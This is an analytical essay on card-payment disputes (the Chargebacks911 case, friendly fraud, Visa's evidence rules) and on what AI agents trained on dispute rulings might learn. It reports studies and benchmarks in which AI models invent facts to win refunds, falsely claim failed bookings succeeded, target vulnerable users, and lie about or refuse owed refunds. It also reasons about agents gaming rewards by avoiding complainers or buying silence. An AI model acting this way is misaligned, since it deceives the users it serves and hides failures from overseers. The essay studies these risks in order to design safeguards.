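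Operators of AI agents could register new companies in the same way. They could also give an agent a new name or version number and argue that its old record no longer applies. Sometimes they would be right, because an update can fix the fault that caused the disputes. A network could keep the old record attached to the operator and its owners, but start a separate count for the new version. The network could then easily spot an operator with a history of bad agents, and an operator that had fixed a fault could show the improvement.

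### Misleading evidence

An online merchant opening an account has to tell its acquirer which website it will sell from. Chargebacks911 called this website the "bank page". When it contested a chargeback, it typically sent the issuer screenshots of the bank page with the subscription terms highlighted, and stated that the customer had seen or should have seen the terms. The FTC alleged that many customers had bought from other pages that did not show those terms.

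According to the complaint, Chargebacks911 checked some of AH Media's bank pages in December 2016 and found a box that customers had to tick to accept the subscription. A few weeks later, it noted that some of what it called the client's "live sites" had no such box, but it kept using screenshots of the bank pages. More than 2,000 of its replies to chargebacks showed a website branded "Aehart", although the order records for nearly all of them named a different brand.

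Issuers could not easily check the screenshots because Chargebacks911 left out the web addresses. In January 2016, Eaton reminded staff of this policy, explaining that a merchant could be fined up to $250,000 if a screenshot showed an address not registered to its account. The FTC also alleged that the company altered some images, and that in 2017, for example, it blurred the terms on a pornographic website's page and covered them with wording that would help the merchant win.

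A merchant's Visa ratio includes disputes the merchant wins, so false evidence would not improve it. False evidence would do more damage to a system that learns from rulings. In the earlier example of a million purchases by AI agents, adjudicators upheld 80% of the 1,500 disputes over harmful purchases. If such evidence cut that to 60%, the number upheld would fall from 1,200 to 900. The agents' record would improve, and training would treat 300 more harmful purchases as acceptable.

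AI models already invent facts to support a claim. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) describes six assistants that tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. The assistants could read real websites, but everyone they messaged was simulated. Claude Fable 5.1 falsely blamed the late claim on the illness of the user's mother. Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons why the user could not complete a bank's identity checks, including that she was abroad. An agent defending its own conduct in a dispute might invent facts too, so an adjudicator would need records that the agent could not write or edit.

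### Refunds before a dispute

Chargebacks911 also sold alerts that help merchants refund buyers before they file a formal dispute, which keeps the complaint out of Visa's dispute ratio. The FTC did not challenge this service.

Refunds like these may be fair compensation, or they may silence the few customers who notice that something is wrong. Suppose two lamp merchants each refund $80 to 200 buyers before any of them files a dispute. The first merchant's courier lost 200 parcels, so the merchant refunds everyone affected and hires a new courier. The second merchant secretly signed up 10,000 buyers for an $80 subscription that none of them wanted. It refunds the 200 who complain and keeps $784,000 from the rest.

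Both merchants refunded $16,000 each and avoided 200 disputes each, so their dispute counts are the same. To tell the merchants apart, a network would need to know why each buyer complained and whether other customers had the same problem.

A network could record refunded complaints separately from disputes, without charging a fee for them, and investigate when many buyers give the same reason. Counting every refunded complaint as a dispute would give merchants less reason to refund buyers quickly. In the example, 200 complaints from buyers about a subscription they didn't know about would justify checking the other 9,800 accounts.

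AI agents can also avoid disputes without behaving better. Suppose an agent books the wrong $390 flight. A prompt refund from its operator would be a good result. But the agent might instead offer a $40 credit on condition that the user doesn't complain, and a user who doubts they would win a dispute might accept. If training penalised only upheld disputes, both responses would earn the same reward, so the operator should record what the user lost and how much of it they got back.

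### Models trained on user feedback

Agents can also learn to hide their mistakes without anyone telling them to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models that are now well behind the best. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The same version also played the users in most of the tests.

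In one test, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it ignored the failed attempt and asked the user for more information, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

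The researchers then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model being trained from learning to falsely tell users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A dispute system would probably catch the lie when the user arrived at the airport without a ticket, but it would be much less likely to catch the discouragement, because a user who never books has no payment to dispute.

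Another test simulated therapy-like conversations with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only some users gave positive feedback when the model encouraged the harmful act. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This happened even when the background did not describe them as gullible.

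Williams and colleagues also found that mixing in safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not reveal this behaviour, because the models scored about the same as before training. Training also produced harmful behaviour in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

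These experiments used no real users, and the feedback came after only one or two exchanges. Dispute rulings come much later and rest on more evidence, so lies that users are sure to discover should be rewarded less often. But training on rulings would still reward a model for targeting users who don't check their purchases or rarely complain. Training on real users' feedback has caused problems too, as with the Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye.

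### Unpaid refunds in a simulated business

Models can also mistreat customers when their instructions only tell them to make money. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the model has to deal with unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and customers who ask for refunds. The model's score is how much money it has at the end.

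In February 2026, Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer $3.50 and then decided not to pay. The model later listed "refund avoidance" among its strategies. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about paying refunds, but Opus 4.8 did not. However, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the later Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

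Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers newer models, and Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists earlier scores:

| Model | Treatment of refund requests | Average final balance when running alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Promised a refund and did not pay it | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied about paying refunds | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid customers $8.54 in total across six competitive games | $11,182 |
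| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused refunds | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused most refunds | $10,537 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, $15,515, and never lied, according to Andon Labs. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and still earned more than Opus 4.7 when the two competed. So models can do well in this test without cheating customers. Refunds are also small compared with the differences in score. Refusing 300 refunds of $3.50 would save $1,050, while GPT-6 Astra finished $4,333 ahead of Opus 5.

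Vending-Bench tests finished models rather than training them, so it cannot show what a model would learn from a penalty for lost disputes. It shows that several advanced models will keep money they owe to customers when the score rewards it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier trial, outside simulation, in which the model promised refunds it never processed. That model also told customers it would meet them in person wearing a blue blazer, so confusion may explain the missing refunds better than greed does.

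### Avoiding customers who complain

An agent could also reduce its disputes by refusing to serve people who are likely to complain. The incentive to do so is easy to calculate, but this is a prediction, and no published experiment has shown a model learning to do it from dispute rulings.

Suppose an agent earns 10 cents for each completed purchase and loses $42 for each upheld dispute. As in the earlier example, 0.5% of purchases are harmful, and adjudicators uphold 80% of disputes over harmful purchases and 40% of disputes over harmless ones.

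| Type of user | Harmful purchases disputed | Harmless purchases disputed | Average penalty per purchase | Average reward per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains often | 60% | 1% | 26.8 cents | −16.8 cents |
| Complains rarely | 20% | 0.1% | 5.0 cents | +5.0 cents |

The agent does better if it turns away the users who complain often. Being more careful would not remove this incentive. Even if the agent never made a harmful purchase, wrongly upheld disputes would cost it 16.8 cents for each purchase by these users, so it would still lose 6.8 cents on average.

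To act on this incentive, the agent would have to predict who will complain. The simulated therapy conversations suggest that training can teach a model to recognise a small group of users from indirect clues. The agent could then turn away likely complainers without openly refusing them, by responding slowly or asking so many questions that they give up.

An operator could test for this by sending the agent identical requests from invented users with different complaint histories. It could also reduce the incentive by basing the penalty on how each user's disputes compare with that user's usual rate. But people may complain often because agents serve them badly, in which case this adjustment would excuse the agents' mistakes.

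### Whether gaming is detectable and costly

Gaming went ahead in the Chargebacks911 case despite leaving plenty of traces, although supporters of dispute-based systems could argue that the traces and the expense will deter most people. An acquirer could have noticed thousands of $1.95 charges to prepaid cards, and anyone comparing the screenshots with the order records could have seen that the brands did not match. In April 2017, Cardone complained that a client was running too many small transactions late in the month, which might alert its acquirers. When another client asked for its transactions to be spread out to look less suspicious, an employee agreed.

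Yet the service ran for six years, and the FTC sued about four years after it ended. *Chargebacks911 Settlement Highlights FTC and AG Scrutiny of Chargeback Mitigation Practices*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, suggests that the case grew out of the FTC's investigations of the company's clients. If so, the FTC found the scheme by investigating the merchants, not from the ratios alone.

One case cannot show how often gaming succeeds. Schemes that acquirers stop within a month rarely end up in court, so the public record probably over-represents those that lasted. That closed accounts had to be replaced repeatedly suggests acquirers were catching many bad merchants, even if they could not keep them from coming back.

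The FTC announced that the defendants would pay $150,000 ($100,000 in civil penalties and $50,000 in legal costs), which is 2.5% of the $6 million the company took in from diluting ratios. If a company has a 50% chance of escaping punishment, a fine has to be more than twice its profit to make the scheme unprofitable on average. The complaint does not give the company's profit, but at those odds $150,000 would be enough only if the company had kept less than $75,000 of the $6 million.

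The settlement's restrictions may have cost the company more. The order bars it from using evidence it knows or should know is misleading and from artificially lowering chargeback rates. It also stops the company from working with merchants that sell cosmetics, supplements or drugs through both automatic subscriptions and paid networks of marketers. Kelley Drye notes an exception for clients that are publicly traded or have more than $100 million in annual revenue.

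Eaton denied wrongdoing. She told Payments Dive that blaming Chargebacks911 for its clients' screenshots was like holding TurboTax, a tax-filing program, responsible for every tax return. That comparison is reasonable where a client supplied false material that nobody could have spotted, but much weaker for images that the company allegedly altered itself. Eaton also described the prepaid card service as short-lived and "not an illegal business", although it ran for six years according to the FTC's dates.

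Some kinds of gaming should be easier to detect with AI agents. If an agent promises a refund and never pays it, software can catch this by comparing the agent's messages with its payments. But investigators may not find anything like Cardone's emails, because a model can learn to game its reward without anyone at the operator intending it. Williams and colleagues found that their models' written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so searching that reasoning for an admission of bad intent would have missed most of those replies.

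General safety tests can also miss gaming. Shortly before the Vending-Bench results for Opus 5 came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet on its automated behavioural audit. The two results are compatible because the audit covers many situations, while Vending-Bench is a business test that rewards only profit. A high audit score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle refunds.

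Developers catch some deceptive models before release. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI abandoned the model because it did not meet safety standards.

Tests are more likely to work if they focus on the people an agent has a reason to mistreat. If an agent deceives only 2% of users, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Even when the test includes two, their conversations may hardly affect the average score. An operator could instead create 100 test users who rarely check their purchases, have the agent make a mistake with each, and count how many the agent tells about the mistake.

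## Friendly fraud: false claims by the complaining side

Buyers can also corrupt a dispute record by disputing valid charges, which is known as friendly fraud. A merchant can lose $80 on a lamp whether the buyer is mistaken or lying, but the two problems need different remedies, since a clearer card statement might prevent the mistake but not the lie.

### Mistakes, regret and lies

Many mistaken claims begin when a buyer doesn't recognise a charge on a card statement. The statement may show the name of the merchant's parent company, or a teenager in the house may have ordered the lamp with a saved card. Other buyers have forgotten a subscription that renews once a year.

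Disputes that stem from regret are harder to classify. The Atlanta Fed (2015) described buyers who change their minds and would rather complain to the bank than explain themselves to the merchant. Some have missed the merchant's refund deadline. In a deliberate false claim, the buyer keeps the item and tells the bank it never arrived.

Merchants may call all of these friendly fraud, but the law protects some of them. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told NBC Chicago in 2024 that a customer who doesn't recognise the merchant's name has a legitimate dispute under the Fair Credit Billing Act and a right to clarification. Robert Painter, who works for a fraud-protection company, told the same outlet that the term was becoming a "catch-all for anything we just don't understand".

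In *When Customers Become Fraudsters*, Mattei and van Wezel (2025) report that their research firm, Datos Insights, asked more than 2,200 consumers whether they had ever disputed a payment knowing that they or a family member had made it.

| Country | Yes, by mistake | Yes, could not pay | Yes, did not want to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 5% | 4% |
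| Singapore | 15% | 7% | 9% |

About half of those who said yes called it a mistake. That answer is hard to reconcile with a question about "knowing", so some people may have misread the question, and others may have hidden a deliberate claim. A survey by Socure, which sells identity checks, found that 35% of Americans had committed friendly fraud, and 29% of that group said it was an accident. Neither survey shows what share of disputes is false, because someone who made one false claim years ago counts the same as someone who makes one every month.

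### Why false claims pay

The card system requires little proof from a buyer who complains, and it credits the buyer before the dispute is resolved. Consumers win nine out of ten disputes and file three-quarters of them without contacting the merchant first, according to Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a white paper that Mastercard sponsored.

Issuers also have a commercial reason to be generous, because unhappy customers can easily switch to another card. In the same research, 76% of issuers saw customers use their cards more after winning a dispute that didn't involve fraud. One in five institutions did not count how many disputes each customer filed, mostly to avoid inconveniencing customers. Counting by card number can also miss repeat claimants, since banks commonly issue a new number after a fraud claim.

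Merchants often give in because contesting a claim costs more than the sale was worth. They reported spending an average of $128 on each chargeback they handled, $48 more than the price of the lamp.

The payments company emerchantpay estimates that 7.9 million UK consumers made friendly fraud claims in a year and that banks compensated 6.5 million of them, according to Financial IT's *£3.5Bn Claimed by Friendly Fraudsters Over 12 Months* (2026). Of those who had reported a valid payment as unauthorised, 38% said they had done so more than twice. The article gives no method for these figures. But if about 80% of false claims succeed, a false claim for an $80 lamp is worth $64 on average and takes very little effort. Most people never make such a claim, which suggests that they refrain more out of honesty than because of the rules.

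### Where the 75% figure comes from

Companies that sell dispute services often put friendly fraud at 75% or 80% of chargebacks. Visa's *What every merchant needs to know about friendly fraud* (2022) says "up to 75 percent" and credits a 2021 report by the research firm Mercator. But Witten's *"Friendly Fraud" is on the rise*, published by Visa's dispute business, Verifi, credits the same figure to "Visa internal reporting". Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026) drops the words "up to" and says Visa's data suggests that friendly fraud makes up 75% of all chargebacks.

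Chargeflow's *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0 Explained* (2022, updated November 2026) uses the number for a different measure, giving 75% as the share of *fraud* at online businesses, and credits Ethoca, a Mastercard business. The 80% figure has no clear source. Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* (2026) traced several of the higher figures in circulation to surveys with no published method.

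Visa, Mastercard, Chargeflow and Chargebacks911 sell services that prevent or contest chargebacks, and higher estimates make those services look more valuable. The more recent estimates are much lower, even though most come from the same industry. They include Visa's merchant survey, *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), and a Juniper Research forecast in Subscription Insider's *Chargeback Requests Could Reach 616 Million by 2031* (2026).

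| Source | Friendly fraud | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargebacks911 | 43.8% | Chargeback losses | Estimates by more than 250 merchants |
| Juniper Research | 22% | All chargebacks | Forecast for 2026 |
| Mattei and van Wezel | 21% | Merchants' chargebacks | 840 merchants |
| Mattei and van Wezel | 14% | Issuers' chargebacks | 18 issuers |
| Visa's 2026 survey | 17% | Fraud disputes only | Merchants' estimates |

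The issuers' figures agree with the merchants' more closely than they seem to. Issuers attributed 14% of all chargebacks to friendly fraud and 57% to fraud by outsiders, so friendly fraud made up about 20% of their fraud chargebacks. That matches the 20% that merchants reported to Visa the year before.

*Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016) has the best independent data, drawn from companies that processed more than 20% of US signature-based card payments in 2013 and 2014. It does not measure friendly fraud, but its figures limit how common friendly fraud could have been. About 20% of Visa and Mastercard chargebacks concerned processing or authorisation errors, which issuers raise without any complaint from a cardholder. If friendly fraud had made up 75% of all chargebacks, about 94% of cardholders' complaints would have been invalid. Online shopping has grown since then,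 but 75% is still hard to believe as an average.

The trend is also unclear. In Visa's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said friendly fraud had increased, yet the share of fraud disputes they attributed to it fell from 20% to 17%. The survey included more European merchants than before, which may have affected both results.

None of these estimates comes from a neutral check of a random sample of disputes. Merchants can see the buyer's device and order history, so they may recognise false claims that issuers miss. But they also have a reason to blame the customer. The AH Media customers who reported subscriptions they knew nothing about could easily have ended up in a merchant's count of friendly fraud.

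Consumer advocates attribute the growth in disputes to people learning their rights, according to PYMNTS's *Card Disputes Projected to Jump 40% as Friendly Fraud Persists*. Visa's chief risk officer partly supported this view, saying that merchants with too many disputes often sell substandard products or services. Juniper expects legitimate consumers to account for about a third of the growth in chargebacks. Merchants are also partly to blame for some forgotten subscriptions, since more than a quarter of those that take recurring payments send no reminder before they charge.

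### How Compelling Evidence 3.0 works

Since April 2023, Visa has let merchants defeat some fraud claims by showing that the cardholder has probably bought from them before. The rule, Compelling Evidence 3.0, applies only when a cardholder denies making an online or other remote purchase, so it does not cover complaints about missing or faulty goods.

Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) sets out the original test. The merchant describes the item and identifies two earlier purchases on the same card, made 120 to 365 days before Visa processes the dispute. Neither may have a fraud report, though an earlier complaint about quality does not disqualify a purchase. At least two of these details must match across all three purchases:

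- the customer's login
- the delivery address
- the device
- the internet (IP) address

One of the matches must be the device or the IP address. The minimum age gives the cardholder time to notice and report a stolen card.

Suppose the lamp buyer claims on 1 April that a thief placed the order. The merchant finds that the same card paid for bulbs in June and a lampshade in October, both ordered from the same phone and login as the lamp. The claim fails the test, and the loss moves to the issuer. The merchant can send this evidence through Verifi before the claim becomes a dispute, or through its acquirer afterwards.

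Visa has since widened the rule. In October 2025 it began automatically checking US payments that pass through its version of 3-D Secure, and in April 2026 it added a fee for each success. Merchants can now also challenge fraud reports that never led to a chargeback (Matthews, 2026, *April 2026 Compelling Evidence 3.0 Update*).

The largest change took effect on 24 October 2026. According to Chargeflow, the earlier purchases can now come from other merchants, except in Chile, and from a linked payment credential such as a token, which stands in for the card number. A merchant could therefore defeat a claim from a first-time customer. Before a dispute, Visa looks for the earlier purchases. Once the dispute begins, the acquirer can submit only payments it processed, so a merchant may not benefit if the customer's other purchases went through different acquirers.

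Mastercard launched a similar programme, First-Party Trust, in the United States in October 2024. Merchants send details of the customer's device, identity, location, delivery and purchase history, either with the payment or during a dispute. According to Total Retail's *Everything Merchants Need to Know About Mastercard's First Party Trust Program*, the loss can shift if the details match two undisputed purchases. Merchant Cost Consulting puts the requirement at three qualifying pieces of data.

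### Results and wrongly defeated claims

In Mattei and van Wezel's survey, 93% of the 165 merchants that used Visa's rule to avoid losses called it effective or very effective. Of 23 issuers, 12 had no opinion. The survey may overstate adoption, because 29% of US merchants said they were already using First-Party Trust within three months of its launch.

When a merchant avoids a loss, that does not show that the cardholder lied. The test shows that someone with similar details has used the card before, but not who placed this order. A matching IP address and delivery address are enough to pass, and everyone in a home shares both. If a flatmate orders a lamp with the cardholder's card without permission, the evidence may look exactly like friendly fraud.

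Subscriptions create another risk because Visa accepts renewals as earlier purchases and lets the merchant reuse the IP address from the original sign-up. If a customer overlooked six months of charges and then reported one as fraud, their failure to dispute the earlier charges could count as evidence against the claim. Visa notes that many subscription disputes fall under "cancelled recurring" instead, which this rule does not cover.

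The rule shifts the loss from the merchant to the issuer, which must then decide whether to charge the customer. The 11 institutions that answered this question held the cardholder liable in 64% of such cases and absorbed the loss in the rest. Visa monitors the quality of merchants' data, though some issuers worried that nobody did. A merchant that falsifies evidence loses the right to use this defence once a dispute has begun, but regains it when the merchant, its acquirer or its service provider confirms in writing that the problem has been fixed. This penalty is mild, given that false evidence could cost an honest customer hundreds of dollars.

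### False claims against AI agents

Evidence from card disputes shows why people make false claims, but not how often they would make them against AI agents.

Users may blame an agent for a choice they regret. Someone who asked for the cheapest flight could later insist they had asked for a refundable one. A signed record of the instruction would settle many such cases. Users may also dispute more charges by honest mistake, because they will see charges from shops they never visited. Since October 2026, Visa has accepted a user's login with an AI agent's payment provider as one of the matching details. That login helps show whose agent placed the order, but not what the user wanted.

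A user's agent could also file claims automatically. This would help people recover small losses they now ignore, but the agent might file weak or invented claims too. In Vals AI's test of refund requests, models made up facts to support a claim.

In the earlier example of a million purchases, users disputed 30% of the harmful purchases and 0.2% of the harmless ones. Suppose automatic filing raises these rates to 90% and 2%, and adjudicators remain as accurate as before.

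| | People file | Agents file |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld disputes over harmful purchases | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Upheld disputes over harmless purchases | 796 | 7,960 |
| Share of upheld disputes that are correct | 60% | 31% |

Adjudicators would identify three times as many harmful purchases, but most of their decisions to uphold a dispute would be wrong. They would also have to decide 24,400 disputes instead of 3,490, so their accuracy might fall.

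A company could also arrange false complaints against a competitor's agent to push it over a dispute limit or distort its training. The attacker doesn't need to win if the limit counts complaints before anyone rules on them, as Visa's does. Small operators would be the easiest targets, because a few dozen complaints could noticeably raise their dispute ratios.

### What false claims would teach a model

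A model trained on false claims could become too cautious. If automatic filing raised the dispute rate for harmless purchases to 2%, the agent's average cost from wrongly upheld disputes would rise from 3.4 to 34 cents per harmless purchase, at the earlier penalty of $42. An agent that earned 10 cents per purchase would then do better to buy nothing.

The agent might also become more cautious about some purchases than others. Digital goods attract false claims because sellers struggle to prove who used them. An agent could learn to avoid digital goods, or to ask for approval so often that it saves the user no time. Some of what it learned would still be useful, such as confirming refund terms and recording the answer.

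An agent that serves customers could learn to give in to threats. Suppose a buyer who received the lamp demands an $80 refund from the merchant's agent and threatens to dispute the charge. The agent's reward falls by 80 for a refund and by 300 for a lost dispute, and false claims succeed 40% of the time. Refusing lowers the reward by 120 on average, so training favours the refund. If the reward fell by 300 for every dispute, including those the merchant won, training would favour the refund even more strongly.

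Reducing the penalty for a lost dispute to 100 would make refusal the better choice, with an average penalty of 40. But a small penalty may not deter real misconduct, because most harmed users never complain. The developer could instead audit a sample of refunds and penalise the agent for paying claims that its records clearly contradict. Without such audits, each payment would encourage more threats and produce no ruling that could be used to correct the model.

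### Fees, records and penalties

The cheapest remedies prevent mistaken claims without deterring anyone. When customers contacted merchants first, the merchants settled 44% of inquiries by answering a question, according to Escalent. Mastercard sells a service that shows the merchant's name, logo and purchase details in the customer's banking app. An agent's operator could similarly send the user a receipt that quotes the original instruction.

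A filing fee would do little to stop deliberate fraud unless it was large. A $10 fee would reduce the average gain from a false claim about the lamp from $64 to $54, but it would make honest claims for less than $10 pointless. Charging only those who lose would be fairer. But if false claims succeed 80% of the time, the charge would have to exceed $320 to make them unprofitable:

0.8 × $80 = 0.2 × $320

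Few honest buyers would risk $320 to recover $80, even with a 90% chance of winning. The risk would deter poorer users most.

Fees could also make the dispute record less useful. Suppose a fee cuts disputes over harmful purchases by a third and disputes over harmless ones by half. In the version of the example where people file their own claims, the share of upheld disputes that are correct would rise from 60% to 67%, but the number of harmful purchases with an upheld dispute would fall from 1,200 to 800. The 400 users who went without a refund would object, even if a developer accepted fewer upheld disputes in exchange for cleaner labels.

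Merchants, banks and card networks can use claimants' records to target repeat offenders more precisely. Of the 388 merchants in Mattei and van Wezel's survey that used other tools against friendly fraud, 72% kept lists of customers who often filed such claims. Socure has organised a group of banks and financial technology companies that looks at each person's disputes, overturned disputes and closed accounts. Visa rejects a remote fraud claim if the issuer has filed more than 35 disputes on the same card within 120 days, a limit few honest customers should reach.

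A simple count of complaints would be unfair to people who use agents heavily. At a harm rate of 0.5%, someone whose agent makes 1,000 purchases a year would have about five valid complaints. A fairer record would count only claims that an adjudicator found to be deliberately false, and let the user see and appeal each entry. Losing a dispute should not be enough to create an entry, because in the example 20% of rejected disputes concerned purchases that were harmful.

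The Payments Association's *Friendly fraud* argues that cardholders who commit friendly fraud should be legally liable. That is reasonable for someone who repeatedly keeps goods and denies receiving them, but intent is hard to prove, and about half the deliberate claimants in the Datos survey said they could not afford the purchase. Repayment and a warning would be a better response to a first offence, with fines or loss of access for repeated, proven lies.

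An operator can also refund a user without treating the claim as true. It might pay the $80 right away but leave the case out of training and the public error rate until someone checks the evidence. Honest users would get their money quickly, and a false claim would cost the operator $80 but wouldn't affect the model's training. To limit sabotage, the operator or network could cap how much any one claimant affects an agent's record, as Visa's older rules did for disputes from a single card. Automatic filers could post a deposit that grows with each claim that an adjudicator finds was made up, while people filing their own first claim would pay nothing.

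## The adjudicator: accuracy and independence from the agent

Even when both sides are honest, a ruling can depend on who presents the better case. Suppose a buyer claims a lamp never arrived, and the seller wins by sending a clear summary of the courier's records instead of a pile of screenshots. The summary helped the adjudicator rule correctly if the buyer did receive the lamp, but it may have made a weak record look convincing if the courier left the lamp at the wrong house. A model trained on the rulings would score the sale as good in either case.

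### AI-written defences at eBay

*Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes eBay software that writes defences against payment disputes. The software drafts several versions from evidence such as tracking data and delivery photographs, scores each one for things like privacy, banned language and correct format, and keeps the best. Defences written this way won 45.7% of disputes, compared with 34.6% in a control group.

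The AI group's 11-percentage-point advantage may partly reflect its mix of disputes, because eBay did not assign disputes to the two groups at random. About three-quarters of the disputes in the AI group were fraud claims, compared with less than half in the control group, and both groups won fraud claims more often than other claims.

| Type of claim | Won with AI-written defence | Won in control group |
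|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 253 of 501 (50.5%) | 345 of 708 (48.7%) |
| Non-delivery | 46 of 152 (30.3%) | 191 of 840 (22.7%) |
| All | 301 of 659 (45.7%) | 536 of 1,548 (34.6%) |

The first two rows of the AI group add up to 653 disputes instead of 659, probably because the study adjusted its non-delivery figures. If the control group had faced the same mix of claims as those 653, its success rate would have been:

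(501 × 345/708 + 152 × 191/840) ÷ 653 = 42.7%

The AI group won 45.8% of the same 653 disputes, so the different mix of claims explains about 8 of the 11 points, leaving a gap of about 3. Sampling error alone could move that figure by nearly 5 points in either direction, so the software may have made no difference overall. The evidence is a little stronger for non-delivery claims, where the gap was 7.5 points (95% confidence interval: 0.2 to 15.7). Clear writing may help more in these claims because a courier's record can settle the question, but the two groups may also have had different evidence.

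Even a randomised trial would show only whether the software wins more disputes. It would not show whether the extra wins were deserved. In the earlier example of a million purchases, operators won 1,494 of 3,490 disputes, or 43%. Suppose better writing raises that to 53%, which means 349 more wins:

| Where the extra wins come from | Upheld disputes over harmful purchases | Upheld disputes over harmless purchases | Share of upheld disputes that are correct |
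|---|---|---|---|
| No extra wins | 1,200 | 796 | 60% |
| All from harmless purchases | 1,200 | 447 | 73% |
| All from harmful purchases | 851 | 796 | 52% |

The operators' success rate is the same in the last two rows, although the rulings became more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to check a sample of the disputes against a record that neither side wrote, such as the courier's database.

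Some rulings depend on who the customer is. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), an interview study of merchants and platform workers, reports that platforms weigh the order's value and the customer's privilege tier as well as the consistency of the evidence. An agent trained on such rulings could learn to treat privileged customers better because their complaints succeed more often.

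### How accurate are AI adjudicators?

Some online shopping platforms ask volunteer jurors to decide disputes between buyers and sellers. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,000 of these cases, each decided by 17 jurors, and tested whether AI models reached the same verdicts. The best single models agreed with the jurors in about 63% of cases. Sellers won 62.6% of all the cases, so a program that always chose the seller would have done about as well. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are now well behind the best, so newer ones may do better.

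The researchers raised agreement to 73% by building a system around a small, cheap model. In tests on a separate set of cases, they added its parts one at a time:

| What the system used | Agreement with jurors |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 54.2% |
| The platform's rules | 58.8% |
| Four set steps of reasoning | 64.1% |
| Choosing and examining evidence piece by piece | 67.3% |
| Discussion among 17 simulated jurors | 70.2% |
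| Guidance from past cases | 72.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the stages before the simulated jury. The full system also processed about 14 times as much text as Gemini 3 Pro, which would be hard to justify in a dispute over an $80 lamp. Agreement with the human jurors is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the jurors could have been wrong. In some close cases, which the human jurors decided 11 to 6, the simulated jurors' first vote matched the result only 37% of the time.

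Adding more AI roles does not always improve accuracy. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares three ways of using one small model to check 300 claims. A simulated tribunal got 164 right, a single judge got 186, and a majority vote of five readings got 196. The vote cost about as much as the tribunal. Changing the order of the passages between readings was enough to change whether the answer was correct for 8% of the claims. An adjudicator that varies this much will give different labels to the same conduct.

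Access to the right evidence may matter more than the number of judges. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested an AI system on appeals by sellers on a large e-commerce platform. A first human reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a second then checked the decision. A basic language model agreed with the second reviewer in 70.8% of cases. Letting it ask for missing information raised agreement to 87.5%. Adding past cases, organised by which checks reviewers had made and what they found, raised it to 95.8%. Giving a basic model the past cases as ordinary text reduced agreement to 63.0%.

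These tests used only about 25 cases. They also counted a request for more information as correct if the human reviewer had used a tool that the model lacked. The system later agreed with human reviewers in 132 of 136 live cases and never reinstated a seller whom the reviewers had kept blocked. This agreement is promising for agent disputes in which the system can ask for a missing receipt or the user's original instruction.

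AI models may also apply rules more consistently than people do. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an older model, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Its decisions followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, although sympathy had influenced 31 US federal judges in the same experiment. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but if the precedent is bad, a consistent adjudicator will repeat the mistake in every case.

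### Familiar writing and persuasive arguments

An AI adjudicator may favour an agent built on the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. The judges gave a similar advantage to other models from their own family, and hiding the models' names made little difference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers asked ten models to judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so the judges saw no distinctive writing style. The judges' preference for their own work disappeared when they did not know who had made each selection. It returned when a selection was labelled as the judge's own, even if the label was false. Writing style and labels may therefore both cause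 bias, and removing the agent's name from a dispute file would address only the labels.

Persuasive writing creates a similar problem. All 14 AI judges in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) were vulnerable to it, and they often gave wrong answers to maths problems higher scores when the wording was persuasive. Removing flattery and emotional appeals may not be enough to prevent this, because *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that the amount of rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how much it misled the judge.

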